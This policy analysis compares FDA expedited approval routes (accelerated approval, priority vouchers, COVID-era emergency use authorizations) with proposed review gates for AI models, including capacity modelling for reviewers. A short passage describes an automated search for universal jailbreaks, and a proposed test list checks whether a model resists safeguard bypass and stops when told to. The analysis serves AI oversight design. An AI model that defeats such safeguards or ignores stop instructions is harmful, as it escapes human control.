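*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, examined how often companies were late with these trials. It covered 278 drugs approved between 1992 and 2021 (*OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff). About a third had unfinished trials, and about a third of those had passed the planned completion date, BioPharma Dive reported. The overdue share is the more worrying figure, because a drug approved in 2021 could hardly have finished its trial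 by 2022. Four companies were more than five years late (Medical Economics, *FDA accelerates drug approvals but then some follow up trials lag*). Over a few years, the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion on 18 drugs with overdue trials (BioWorld, *US OIG looks at accelerated approvals by the numbers*).

Cancer drugs make up much of the program. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu et al., 2024) examined 46 approved uses of cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up. For 20 of them (43%), a confirmatory trial had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The FDA had converted 29 uses to regular approval, companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still undecided. The FDA therefore made at least nine conversions without proof of either benefit, usually on evidence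 that the drug delayed tumor growth. Some of the unproven drugs may well work, but for more than half of the 46 uses, doctors had prescribed the drug for at least five years without knowing whether it helped patients live longer or better.

Safety problems also emerge after approval. Of 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020, the FDA later took safety action on 36, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. Most of these actions were new warnings. Six drugs received boxed warnings and two left the market for safety reasons. The figures don't include a comparison with drugs approved normally, so they can't show that the faster route caused the problems.

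#### Aduhelm

The best-known failure of accelerated approval is Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped its two large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted they would fail. With more data, one trial showed that patients on the high dose declined about 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial, which had the same design, showed no benefit.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favorable trial of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, could serve as the main evidence that it worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The agency's own statisticians also objected. The FDA still granted accelerated approval in June 2021, because the drug removed amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in patients' brains, and the agency judged this reasonably likely to help. The advisers had never voted on that argument,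 and an FDA official had told them that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate for clinical benefit.

Biogen had until 2030 to report results from a confirmatory trial of aducanumab. Medicare, which would have paid for most patients, restricted coverage to people in clinical trials, and sales stayed tiny. In 2024 Biogen dropped the drug and ended the confirmatory trial early.

The reviewers and advisers did the core check thoroughly, and the FDA approved the drug despite the result. No emergency forced it to, and the lower standard it used had been in the rules for almost 30 years. The process failed because officials could switch to that standard after seeing that the drug would struggle to meet the higher one. An AI law with a normal and an expedited standard could prevent this by settling which one applies before any test results come in.

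HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a review of 24 approvals, identified problems with those of Aduhelm and two other drugs. The FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers, its advisers or both, and two of the drugs are now off the market. The inspector general began the review because of Aduhelm, so three in 24 may overstate how common such cases are.

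#### The 2022 reform

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA clearer power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must also report on the trial's progress every six months, as RAPS notes. The timing of the requirement matters because a company that wants approval will start a trial to get it. After approval, the regulator's main threat is to take the drug away from patients who are using it, which is slow and unpopular. It will take some years to find out whether the change makes companies finish their trials on time.

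### The one-to-two-month voucher

A newer program, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, aims to cut review time much further, to one to two months. FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced it in June 2025. A drug can qualify by responding to a public health crisis, being a breakthrough, filling a large medical need, being affordable or bringing manufacturing to the United States, according to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. The agency says voucher drugs must meet the same standards as any others.

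The pilot was meant for at most five drugs but grew to 22. By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of them, several at least eight months sooner than usual, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). Nine were still in the program. The remaining one appears to be bitopertin, a drug for the rare blood disorder porphyria. A table in *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (CSPI, 2026), a comment by a consumer group that wants the program closed, lists it as not approved.

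The same table shows that the FDA often missed its target. The first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the voucher. One drug was approved three days after its voucher, so its review must have been nearly finished already. Without that drug, the average is 119 days. These figures only approximate review times, because a company may receive a voucher before or after it applies.

#### Who decides

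Under FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026), a staff manual in force since January, the review team presents its findings and a preliminary recommendation to a council made up mostly of senior FDA leaders. The council votes by simple majority. The head of the FDA center responsible for the drug then makes the final recommendation and must explain it in writing. The commissioner chairs the council but doesn't vote on approvals.

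*FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press article that drew on interviews with seven current or recent employees, describes a less orderly process. People familiar with the process said that the leaders' committee decided by vote and that staff reviewers had no vote. The FDA's drug director, George Tidmarsh, and then its principal deputy commissioner, Sara Brenner, reportedly declined to sign approvals because they doubted that the program was legal. The job then passed to the deputy chief medical officer. The article appeared three days after the current manual took effect, so some practices it describes may have changed.

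The program also created pressure to shorten an early step of the review. The drugmaker Eli Lilly wanted the 60-day completeness check for its obesity pill cut to one week, and the FDA agreed to two. One person involved told Perrone that data on the pill's chemistry still appeared to be missing. When reviewers objected, a senior official reportedly said they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The FDA approved the pill on April 1, 2026. An HHS spokesman said reviewers can adjust timelines as needed. No public evidence suggests that the pill is unsafe, but the completeness check is meant to keep reviewers from having to guess about this kind of missing data.

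#### The safety disputes

Reviewers could still slow a drug down. In January they delayed bitopertin over its trial data and a risk of abuse, and delayed the diabetes drug Tzield after reports of harm, including a death, according to RAPS's *This week at FDA drug voucher program hits a snag*. In May Tzield's maker, Sanofi, reportedly asked to leave the program because a political appointee had interfered with the review. Companies rarely ask for a slower route, and the request suggests that a fast review is worth less to a company that doubts who is making the decision.

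Critics think the timetable itself is unsafe. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor, told Perrone that reviews of one to two months have no scientific precedent, and Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS's *DIA*). CSPI cites a study in which drugs from the FDA's older expedited programs had a 38% higher rate of later safety changes to their labels than other drugs. That study covered approvals from 1997 to 2014, so it can't establish how safe two-month reviews are. Drugs for serious illnesses may also need more label changes regardless of review length.

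There is stronger evidence that politics influenced who received a voucher than who passed the review. Ten of the 22 drugs belong to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. On April 18, 2026, President Trump ordered the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and it issued three within six days. None of the three had won approval by mid-November. A president could use vouchers the same way in an emergency, because crisis response is one of the official grounds for granting them.

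#### Its status in late 2026

Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. On November 12 Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the program, though HHS says the pilot continues. *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that the leaders' council has gone dormant and career scientists are again managing the timelines. The two latest voucher drugs won approval without going before the council. One of them, a pancreatic cancer drug, took about as long as breakthrough cancer drugs normally do, so the voucher probably did little to speed it up.

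Representative Jake Auchincloss calls the program illegal because Congress never passed a law creating it (Office of Rep. Auchincloss (2026)). Dan Troy, the FDA's chief lawyer under George W. Bush, told Perrone that federal law gives the commissioner broad discretion over how the agency handles reviews, but that the program may be short-lived because it isn't codified. An AI agency that created its expedited review during an emergency would have the same weakness, and its staff might refuse to sign, as Tidmarsh and Brenner reportedly did.

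### Did the core checks survive?

The checks held in the older programs that only speed up the reviewer. Reviewers still examine evidence that the drug works and still refuse drugs that fall short. The deadline studies suggest some loss of quality when time runs out, but the size of the loss is uncertain and may be zero. Accelerated approval, by contrast, lets a drug onto the market before anyone has completed the core check. The rest of the check came late for many drugs and never came for some.

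The voucher program probably kept its core checks in most cases, given one apparent refusal and two delays over safety. That judgment relies heavily on anonymous insiders, and the program's first approval came only in December 2025. If these drugs resemble those Downing and colleagues followed, most of their safety problems have yet to appear.

An AI gate could copy several parts of this system. The review clock could start only when the developer's file is complete, so that an incomplete file uses up the developer's time and not the reviewer's. If the review misses its deadline, the model could stay unreleased, as a drug does. The gate could require an official who overrules the reviewers to give written reasons, as the voucher manual requires of center directors. If a model is released on provisional evidence, the follow-up monitoring should already be running, in line with the 2022 reform.

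Priority review would be harder to copy. A drug company finishes its trials before it applies, so the FDA can review the application faster without losing any data. In the hospital example, the 30 days are for testing the model, so a five-day review means fewer tests. The gate could work more like priority review if developers had to run and document a standard set of tests before applying. The reviewer could then spend the five days checking the results and repeating the most important tests.

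AI reviewers also have weaker evidence than drug reviewers. Controlled trials can answer narrow questions, such as whether novices with access to a model do better at a laboratory task than novices with only a search engine, but they can't measure the chance of a rare disaster. Most tests for dangerous capabilities are surrogates, since breaking into a practice network only suggests what a model would do to a real one. Accelerated approval also relies on surrogates, but cancer researchers can check after five years how often patients benefited. Nobody has done this for AI tests, and it's unclear what a confirmatory trial would look like when the outcome is an attack on a hospital.

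Drug researchers also largely agree on which events to count as signs of trouble. Carpenter and the FDA disagreed about the data and the statistics, but both accepted withdrawals and boxed warnings. AI has no official equivalent of a boxed warning, and developers change or replace their models every few months for many reasons. If an expedited AI review let through more defects than the normal one, people might not notice for years.

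## Emergency use authorization, a lower standard fixed in advance

Drug law also has a gate for declared emergencies. Through an emergency use authorization (EUA), the FDA can allow an unapproved drug, vaccine or test to be used on less evidence than it normally requires, under a standard that Congress set in advance. The military was the first to use the procedure, for an anthrax vaccine in 2005, but it faced its heaviest pressure in 2020.

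### How section 564 works

The procedure is in section 564 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*. It starts with a determination that there is an emergency or a threat of one. The Secretary of Homeland Security can find a heightened risk of a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attack, or make a formal "material threat" finding. The Secretary of Defense can find a similar risk to US forces, and the health secretary can find a public health emergency. A "significant potential" for an emergency is enough. In August 2025 the health secretary made such a finding about the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*.

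The health secretary then declares that circumstances justify emergency authorizations. This declaration allows the FDA to issue authorizations but does not itself authorize any product. For COVID-19, Secretary Alex Azar made both the determination, on February 4, 2020, and the declaration for drugs and vaccines, on March 27. Neither depended on the national emergency that President Trump declared on March 13.

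Each product then needs its own decision. The statute gives this decision to the health secretary too, but in practice the FDA commissioner makes it, after consulting the heads of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the department's preparedness office if time allows. The commissioner has to reach four conclusions:

- The threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
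- It is reasonable to believe, from all the available evidence, that the product may be effective.
- The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
- There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

The second criterion lowers the standard most. Normal approval requires well-controlled studies, but this criterion includes them only "if available". FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) confirms that "may be effective" requires less evidence, and lets the agency judge how much case by case. Congress fixed the wording of the standard in advance but set no minimum amount of data.

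The FDA attaches conditions to an authorization. As far as practicable, it must make sure that patients learn about the risks and their right to refuse, and that someone monitors and reports harmful effects. It can also restrict who distributes, administers or receives the product.

The authorization lasts until the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it. The agency must review it periodically but isn't required to revoke it when the criteria no longer hold. Section 564 also commits these decisions to "agency discretion", wording that usually keeps courts from reviewing them. If a commissioner authorizes a useless drug, a judge is unlikely to intervene, so resistance has to come from inside the agency or from the public.

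Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) describe how the FDA relied heavily on EUAs in 2020 while the Trump administration repeatedly put political pressure on health officials. Four products show how well the EUA design worked under these conditions.

### Hydroxychloroquine

On March 19, 2020, Trump said the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine could be a "game changer" against COVID-19. The FDA authorized it on March 28, the day after Azar's declaration, for hospitalized patients who could not join a trial. FDA (2020) later listed its evidence as laboratory tests on cells, a brief report on 100 patients in China, and a French survey of 20 patients who were not randomly assigned to treatment. The drug also had a long safety record in other diseases.

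The request came from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which belongs to the same department as the FDA. BARDA's head, Rick Bright, objected that some imported doses came from factories the FDA had not inspected. The FDA said it had tested samples of the imported drugs. By June, Bright had been transferred to NIH and was seeking reinstatement, according to the Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020).

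The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, more than six weeks after it first raised safety concerns, according to BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations*. By then a large randomized trial had found no benefit. The agency's pharmacologists had also rechecked the cell studies the FDA relied on in March and concluded that the authorized dose would put far too little of the drug in patients' lungs to stop the virus. A fixed list of checks that included this calculation might have exposed the problem before the FDA authorized the drug.

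The FDA upheld the revocation despite a campaign to reverse it. Trade adviser Peter Navarro pressed FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn to reauthorize the drug, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Steven Hatfill, a doctor volunteering at the White House, drafted a new request and gave it to a Detroit hospital system to submit under its own name. The FDA refused the request in August. Local 10's *Panel details pressure campaign for unproven COVID treatment* (2022) notes that Democrats led the subcommittee, but the subcommittee's account draws on emails and Hahn's testimony.

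The refusal had limited effect, though, because hydroxychloroquine was already an approved drug and doctors could keep prescribing it for COVID-19. Officials in the health department worked on a document to remind them of that.

### Antibody tests

Antibody tests show whether someone has had the virus in the past. On March 16, 2020, the FDA let companies sell them without an EUA if they had validated the tests themselves, notified the agency and labeled them properly. Shah and Shuren explained in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that researchers urgently needed to know how far the virus had spread, and that nobody was supposed to use these tests to diagnose patients. The FDA counted on a second safeguard, since only certified laboratories could use an unauthorized test.

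Then government officials began promoting the tests as a way to reopen the economy. By the end of April, 164 commercial manufacturers had notified the FDA, and some had falsified their data, MedTech Dive reported. Even a modest error rate can make most positive results false. If 1% of people have had the virus and a test wrongly flags 5% of the rest, testing 1,000 people will produce at most 10 true positives and about 50 false ones.

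On May 4 the FDA gave commercial manufacturers ten business days to apply for authorization and recommended minimum accuracy levels. It later removed 225 tests from its website. The two officials in charge of test policy wrote in 2021 that other factors may have contributed but "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen", as quoted in Quartz's *The FDA regrets flooding the market with Covid-19 antibody tests*. They said they would have required authorization before sale if they had known what they later learned.

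The FDA was stricter about tests for the virus itself, which also had a downside. FDA Law Blog's *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19* describes authorization as a bottleneck for laboratories and points to the damage from testing delays early in the pandemic. In August the health department overrode the FDA and announced that laboratories needed no authorization for tests they developed themselves.

### Convalescent plasma

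Plasma from people who have recovered from COVID-19 contains antibodies that might help the sick. Hahn said the FDA had struggled to persuade universities to run randomized trials, so it collected data from a treatment program led by the Mayo Clinic. The agency was preparing an authorization for mid-August, but NIH director Francis Collins and others thought the evidence was too weak, and the FDA delayed it. Trump reportedly wanted the decision before the Republican convention opened on August 24. On August 22 he publicly accused the FDA of stalling, and the agency authorized plasma the next day.

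The FDA's latest analysis covered patients under 80 who were not on ventilators and had received plasma within three days of diagnosis. Survival after a week was 35% better among those who received plasma rich in antibodies than among those who received weaker plasma. At a White House press conference, Hahn treated this relative difference as an absolute one, saying that 35 of every 100 sick people would have been saved. If 10 in 100 patients would otherwise have died, cutting deaths by 35% would save three or four of them. Hahn apologized the next day. The analysis also couldn't show that plasma was better than no plasma, because everyone in it had received some.

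It is unclear whether this gate held. NIH's doubts did delay the decision, and Peter Marks, the career scientist who ran the FDA's vaccine and biologics center, supported the authorization. But Hahn told Trump on the afternoon of August 22 that the agency was close to a decision or had already made one. Marks emailed him the new results that evening, so a bad result might have come too late to change the decision.

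### The vaccine standard

Vaccines go to millions of healthy people, so even a rare side effect can do a lot of harm. In the summer of 2020 the FDA decided to ask vaccine makers for much more than section 564 requires. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), the guidance it published that October, set out the main requests:

- The vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases, and the lower end of the margin of error should be above 30%.
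- The median follow-up should be at least two months after the last dose, so half of the participants would have been under observation for that long.
- Well over 3,000 vaccinated people should be followed for serious side effects for at least a month.
- The placebo group should generally have at least five severe cases, so that reviewers could check whether the vaccine made later infections worse.

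The FDA also expected to hold an open meeting of its outside advisers before authorizing any vaccine. Hahn said the FDA chose two months based on when harmful effects usually appear. The interval would also help show whether protection outlasted the body's first immune response.

The two-month request made authorization before the November 3 election almost impossible, because half of a trial's participants would have needed their second dose by early September. Pfizer's trial had started only in late July and had enrolled about 30,000 people by the third week of September, on its way to 44,000, according to TribLive.

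#### The fight over publication

The FDA sent a draft to the health department and the White House in September. Hahn told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that chief of staff Mark Meadows and others objected to the two-month provision. Hahn refused to change the draft, partly because he expected the press to report any change and people to trust the vaccine less. On September 23 Trump called the guidance "a political move" that the White House might not approve. That month, nine companies developing vaccines publicly pledged to apply for authorization only after a large trial had demonstrated safety and efficacy.

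The FDA found another way to publish, through papers for a meeting of its vaccine advisers. Marks circulated a draft with an appendix that summarized what the agency had already told companies, including the two-month request. The FDA posted the papers on October 6. Hahn told the White House beforehand but did not ask for permission. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) reports that the formal guidance followed within hours, and Hahn said that Meadows had called to approve it. Two unnamed officials denied that anyone had blocked the guidance, according to KUNC's *FDA releases long awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020), but the timing makes that hard to believe.

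#### The December authorizations

Pfizer announced its first results on November 9 and applied on November 20. In its trial of about 44,000 people, 8 of the vaccinated and 162 of those on placebo fell ill with COVID-19. The two groups were about equal in size, so the efficacy was roughly 1 − 8/162, or 95%. The advisers met in public on December 10 and voted 17 to 4 in favor, with one abstention. The FDA authorized the vaccine the next day. It authorized Moderna's on December 18. Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people had 11 cases among the vaccinated and 185 among those on placebo.

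Meadows reportedly demanded Hahn's resignation if the FDA did not authorize Pfizer's vaccine by the end of December 11. By then the core check was over, and Hahn had told Meadows the evening before that the agency would go ahead. The threat may have changed the timing of the authorization, but probably not the decision.

The gate held, but it was never put to its hardest test, which would have been an October application with excellent early results and only three weeks of follow-up. Refusing that application would have meant holding back an apparently effective vaccine just before an election.

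### Russia and Britain

Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine on August 11, 2020, after trials with 76 volunteers and before its large trial had begun. If none of 76 people has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be almost 4% at the 95% confidence level. If none of 3,000 people has it, the limit is about 0.1%. In February 2021 the developers reported efficacy of about 92% from a trial of about 20,000 people, though outside scientists questioned the data. Russian officials may well have picked a good vaccine, but the gate failed because they registered it before the main safety and efficacy trial could affect their decision.

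Britain used a temporary route similar to the American one. Regulation 174 of its Human Medicines Regulations allows the supply of an unlicensed medicine in response to threats such as the spread of a disease. The British regulator authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 2, nine days before the FDA, using data from the same trial. It had reviewed the data as they came in, and its expert advisers met in private. The nine days mattered because more than 2,000 Americans were dying of COVID-19 each day, though the first shipments were too small to prevent most of those deaths. But the American route let outsiders examine the evidence before the decision.

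### Why the vaccine standard held

Blocking the guidance in September did not remove the two-month request from companies' plans, because the FDA had explained it to them while they were designing their trials. The law had little to do with this, since the guidance was nonbinding and section 564 would have allowed an authorization on much weaker evidence.

The companies also had a commercial reason to support the guidance, because a vaccine that people distrust is hard to sell. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry backs clear FDA standards for COVID vaccine authorization* (2020) reports that they supported it. Without an application from a company, the FDA would have had very little to authorize. The public advisory meeting then gave Marks and Hahn a routine reason to publish the standard.

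| Decision in 2020 | Written minimum of evidence | Public advisers | Career staff | Outside allies | Did the check hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine, authorization | No | No | Accepted thin data | Few | Probably not |
| Hydroxychloroquine, revocation and refusal | No | No | Found it unlikely to work | NIH | Yes |
| Antibody tests, March policy | No | No | Did not review them before sale | Few at first | No |
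| Convalescent plasma | No | No | FDA's Marks in favor, NIH doubtful | Few before the decision | Unclear |
| Vaccines | Yes | Yes | Insisted on two months | Nine companies | Yes |

These decisions all come from one agency in one year, so we can't tell from them how much each part contributed. Public advisers were evidently not essential, because the FDA stood firm on hydroxychloroquine without them, though by then it had results from randomized trials. The FDA was weakest when it had neither good trial data nor a written minimum, because reviewers can rarely rule out that a drug "may be effective".

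Career staff were not enough either, because political appointees could overrule them. Hahn later said that making the FDA independent of the health department deserved strong consideration.

### An emergency authorization for AI

An AI law could copy the order of section 564 and add the minimum that Congress left out. In the hospital example, a declaration of a cyber emergency would release no model. It would let a developer request authorization for one model and one use, such as tracing intruders in hospital networks. The reviewer would then have five days for a short list of tests, with passing scores that lawmakers or the agency had set in calm times:

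- whether the model can break into a well-defended network unaided
- whether expert attackers can get around its safeguards
- whether it stays within the access it has been given and stops when told to
- whether it traces intruders on a practice hospital network better than models that have already passed the full review

The last test combines two of the FDA's criteria, possible benefit and the lack of an alternative. It could settle many requests quickly, because a slightly older model that has passed the full review may be good enough.

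AI tests go out of date much faster than drug standards, so a list of tests from two years earlier might miss the main danger. The vaccine guidance suggests a solution, because the FDA wrote it during the emergency but before it knew the results of the large trials. An AI reviewer could likewise be allowed to replace an outdated test, but only before seeing the model's results on any of the tests.

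The authorization would limit access to named response teams, who would use the model on the developer's servers. The developer would log their use and report incidents within a day. The Commerce Department's list of approved organizations for Mythos 5 suggests such a limit is practical. Revocation should be stricter than under section 564. If the model fails a later test or the developer stops reporting, access should end automatically, without waiting for an official to admit a mistake. The full review would continue throughout.

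Public meetings of advisers would be harder to copy for AI, because details of a model's hacking abilities could help attackers. The FDA's vaccine guidance allowed a closed session for manufacturing secrets, and an AI panel could similarly discuss dangerous details in private, then publish its vote and reasons.

The main difference from medicine is that nobody can recall copied model weights. When the FDA revoked hydroxychloroquine's authorization, it could stop further distribution from the national stockpile, and each pill already handed out could be used only once. Anyone with a leaked copy of a model can make more copies and keep using them after the emergency ends. Emergency authorization therefore makes sense only for models that stay under the developer's control, and a release of weights should have to pass the full review.

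That rule would be harmful if an attack cut hospitals off from the internet and they needed a local copy. The reviewer could allow one on a locked, guarded machine, but would have to count possible theft among the risks.

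## Review capacity built before the crisis

A five-day review takes five days only if the reviewer can start at once. If the testers are busy with other models or still waiting for security clearances, the developer of the hospital model may wait a month for the review to begin, and officials will reasonably ask why the model can't be released in the meantime. On this argument, most waivers are a response to slow review, so a gate stays binding only to the extent that its reviewers can keep up.

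Slow review doesn't explain every waiver, though nobody has counted waivers by cause. When White House officials pushed for hydroxychloroquine in the summer of 2020, the FDA had already made its decision, and they wanted a different one. But slowness is the complaint most likely to persuade people with no stake in the release, and a government can address it before an emergency begins.

### When the reviewer runs out of time

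In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal AI law. It would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that such a requirement binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, since the more overloaded the center is, the more models go out unexamined.

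Automatic release prevents a government from keeping models off the market by underfunding the office that reviews them. But it also gives anyone who wants weaker review a reason to underfund that office.

Under an automatic hold, a model stays unreleased until the reviewer decides, as a drug does when its FDA review runs late. This protects the public from models that haven't been fully reviewed, but every late review gives one more company a good case for a waiver. That case is strongest in an emergency, when the reviewer is also likely to be furthest behind.

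A law could also let the developer open the model to a limited group of users while the review continues. The GPT-5.6 preview in June worked roughly like this. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics, and it kept testing during the preview. Someone has to choose the users, however, and teiss reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disliked "the government picking the customers", though he said extensive testing was not a bad idea. Publishing criteria for who qualifies would address part of that complaint.

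Khan suggests replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. That would help a reviewer who needs one more week to explain a strange result, but would do little for one with months of other models waiting.

### How a backlog becomes a waiver

Suppose a reviewer can finish 4 models a month on average. Developers submit models at random times, some reviews take much longer than others, and the reviewer handles one model at a time in order of arrival. In the standard mathematical treatment of such a queue, the average time in months from submission to a finished review is

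*1 / (capacity − arrivals)*

If 3 models arrive each month, the average is 1/(4 − 3), or one month, although the review itself takes about a week. If 3.8 arrive, the average is 1/(4 − 3.8), or five months. The workload has grown by 27% and the delay fivefold, because a reviewer with almost no spare time can't catch up after a busy week.

The last column below gives the share of reviews that would still be unfinished after one month. It assumes that the reviewer completes late reviews even if the developer has already released the model.

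| Reviews the office can finish per month | Models arriving per month | Average time to a finished review | Unfinished after one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 month | 37% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 5 months | 82% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 25 days | 30% |
| 3 | 3.8 | Keeps growing | Eventually almost all |

With automatic release after a month, 82% of the models in the second row would be released before anyone had finished reviewing them. An official could cause this by leaving a few review jobs vacant, without anyone signing a waiver or having to give reasons. The rules would still require a review of every model.

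If a quarter of the testers left to help the hospitals during an emergency, the office could move from the second row to the last. The urgent model would presumably be reviewed first, which would make the other models wait longer. Under automatic release, those models would then go out without review, even if the gate handled the urgent one perfectly.

In the third row, capacity for one extra review a month cuts the average delay from five months to 25 days. Real offices have several teams and can plan around big releases, so their exact figures would differ, but delays rise steeply near full capacity in almost any queue. A review office that can keep up in a crisis therefore needs staff who look underused in an ordinary month, which is difficult to defend in a budget hearing.

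### Precedents for preparing early

Britain's medicines regulator saved time on COVID-19 vaccines by starting its reviews before the trials ended. In a rolling review, the company sends each part of its evidence as soon as it is ready, beginning with laboratory and animal studies, and the reviewers send back questions while the trial continues. The regulator was reviewing Pfizer's early data by October 2020 and had the final results by about November 23. It authorized the vaccine about nine days later, on December 2. The reviewers could finish that quickly because they had already reviewed most of the evidence.

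An AI developer could similarly submit versions of a model during training. Early data on a vaccine stay valid, but later training can add skills to a model or weaken its safeguards, so the reviewer would have to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

RECOVERY, a British trial of COVID-19 treatments, enrolled its first patient on March 19, 2020, nine days after its organizers at Oxford drafted the protocol. They could move that fast because the health service already had research nurses in hospitals across the country, and because they asked doctors for very little paperwork and took much of the follow-up data from existing records. By early June more than 11,000 patients had joined.

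On June 5 the trial's leaders announced that hydroxychloroquine did not help. Within 28 days, 25.7% of the patients who received it had died, against 23.5% of those who received only usual care. On June 16 they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. It cut deaths from about 41% to 29% among patients on ventilators, and from about 26% to 23% among those receiving oxygen without a ventilator. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit.

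The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine nine days after the RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient. RECOVERY had a result on the drug 11 weeks after that first enrollment, which is too slow for the hospital example but was quick enough to influence treatment during the first year of the pandemic. The trial was this fast because it used a network that Britain had funded long before.

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries took up in 2021, aims to extend this kind of preparation so that vaccines, treatments and tests are ready within 100 days of the World Health Organization declaring an international emergency. For COVID-19, 326 days passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first authorization of Pfizer's vaccine. The plan relies on prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and on trial networks that stay open between outbreaks. Preparation of this kind helped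 researchers in Uganda in 2025 begin a trial of a vaccine against the Sudan type of Ebola four days after the government declared an outbreak, using doses already in the country. The outbreak was too small to show whether the vaccine worked.

#### Mine-resistant vehicles

The US military tested its mine-resistant vehicles while sending them to Iraq, where roadside bombs were killing many of its troops. Marine commanders had asked for 1,169 of them in February 2005, but the purchase became the Pentagon's top priority only in May 2007, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates intervened. Testing had little to do with that two-year delay, so faster review would not have prevented it.

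The Pentagon then bought existing designs from several companies at once and set off explosives under sample vehicles at a proving ground in Maryland. It ordered production before all the tests were finished, putting blast protection first and leaving much of the work on reliability and handling for later. By the end of 2007, about 1,500 vehicles had reached Iraq. Test results could still change decisions. The Marine Corps stopped buying Oshkosh's Alpha model after an initial order of 100 because it fell short in testing.

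The tall, heavy vehicles also tended to roll over. A military report counted 66 accidents between November 2007 and June 2008, and nearly 40 of them were rollovers. Some soldiers drowned when their vehicles tipped into canals. Testing the blast protection first was probably still right, because bombs were the greater danger. Staged release of an AI model would follow the same logic. The most dangerous capabilities would be tested before anyone gets access, and slower tests would continue while a small group uses the model.

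### What the United States and Britain have ready

CAISI is small for the job that OpenAI and others want to give it. The think tank IFP puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overhead, so the whole budget would pay for roughly 43 and leave nothing for computing. IFP thinks CAISI needs $26 million for a minimal version of its job and $84 million to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan. The president's 2027 budget requests $27 million.

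Khan expects the main constraints to be the salaries of scarce experts and the cost of classified computing facilities, since running tests takes much less computing power than training a model. More funding would therefore take a while to speed up reviews.

CAISI has nevertheless done a fair amount of testing. In May 2026 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. If the count began with CAISI's first agreements with developers in August 2024, that is about two a month, though evaluations vary widely in depth. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers see what the underlying model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities and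 bring in evaluators from other agencies.

The center has become less stable since then. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed the center's new director in April after four days and stopped the center from publishing its assessments in June. The next director resigned within months. By November the center had no permanent head and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the government had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. This might bring the center more money, but it also makes the center easier to pressure.

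Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced a bill on June 25 that would establish CAISI in law. According to Transformer, the bill would authorize $20 million, the most a procedural rule allowed. A separate draft had proposed $100 million.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at one-eighth of AISI's, probably because it leaves out the loan. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their summer models credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, though CAISI may have found some that it kept classified.

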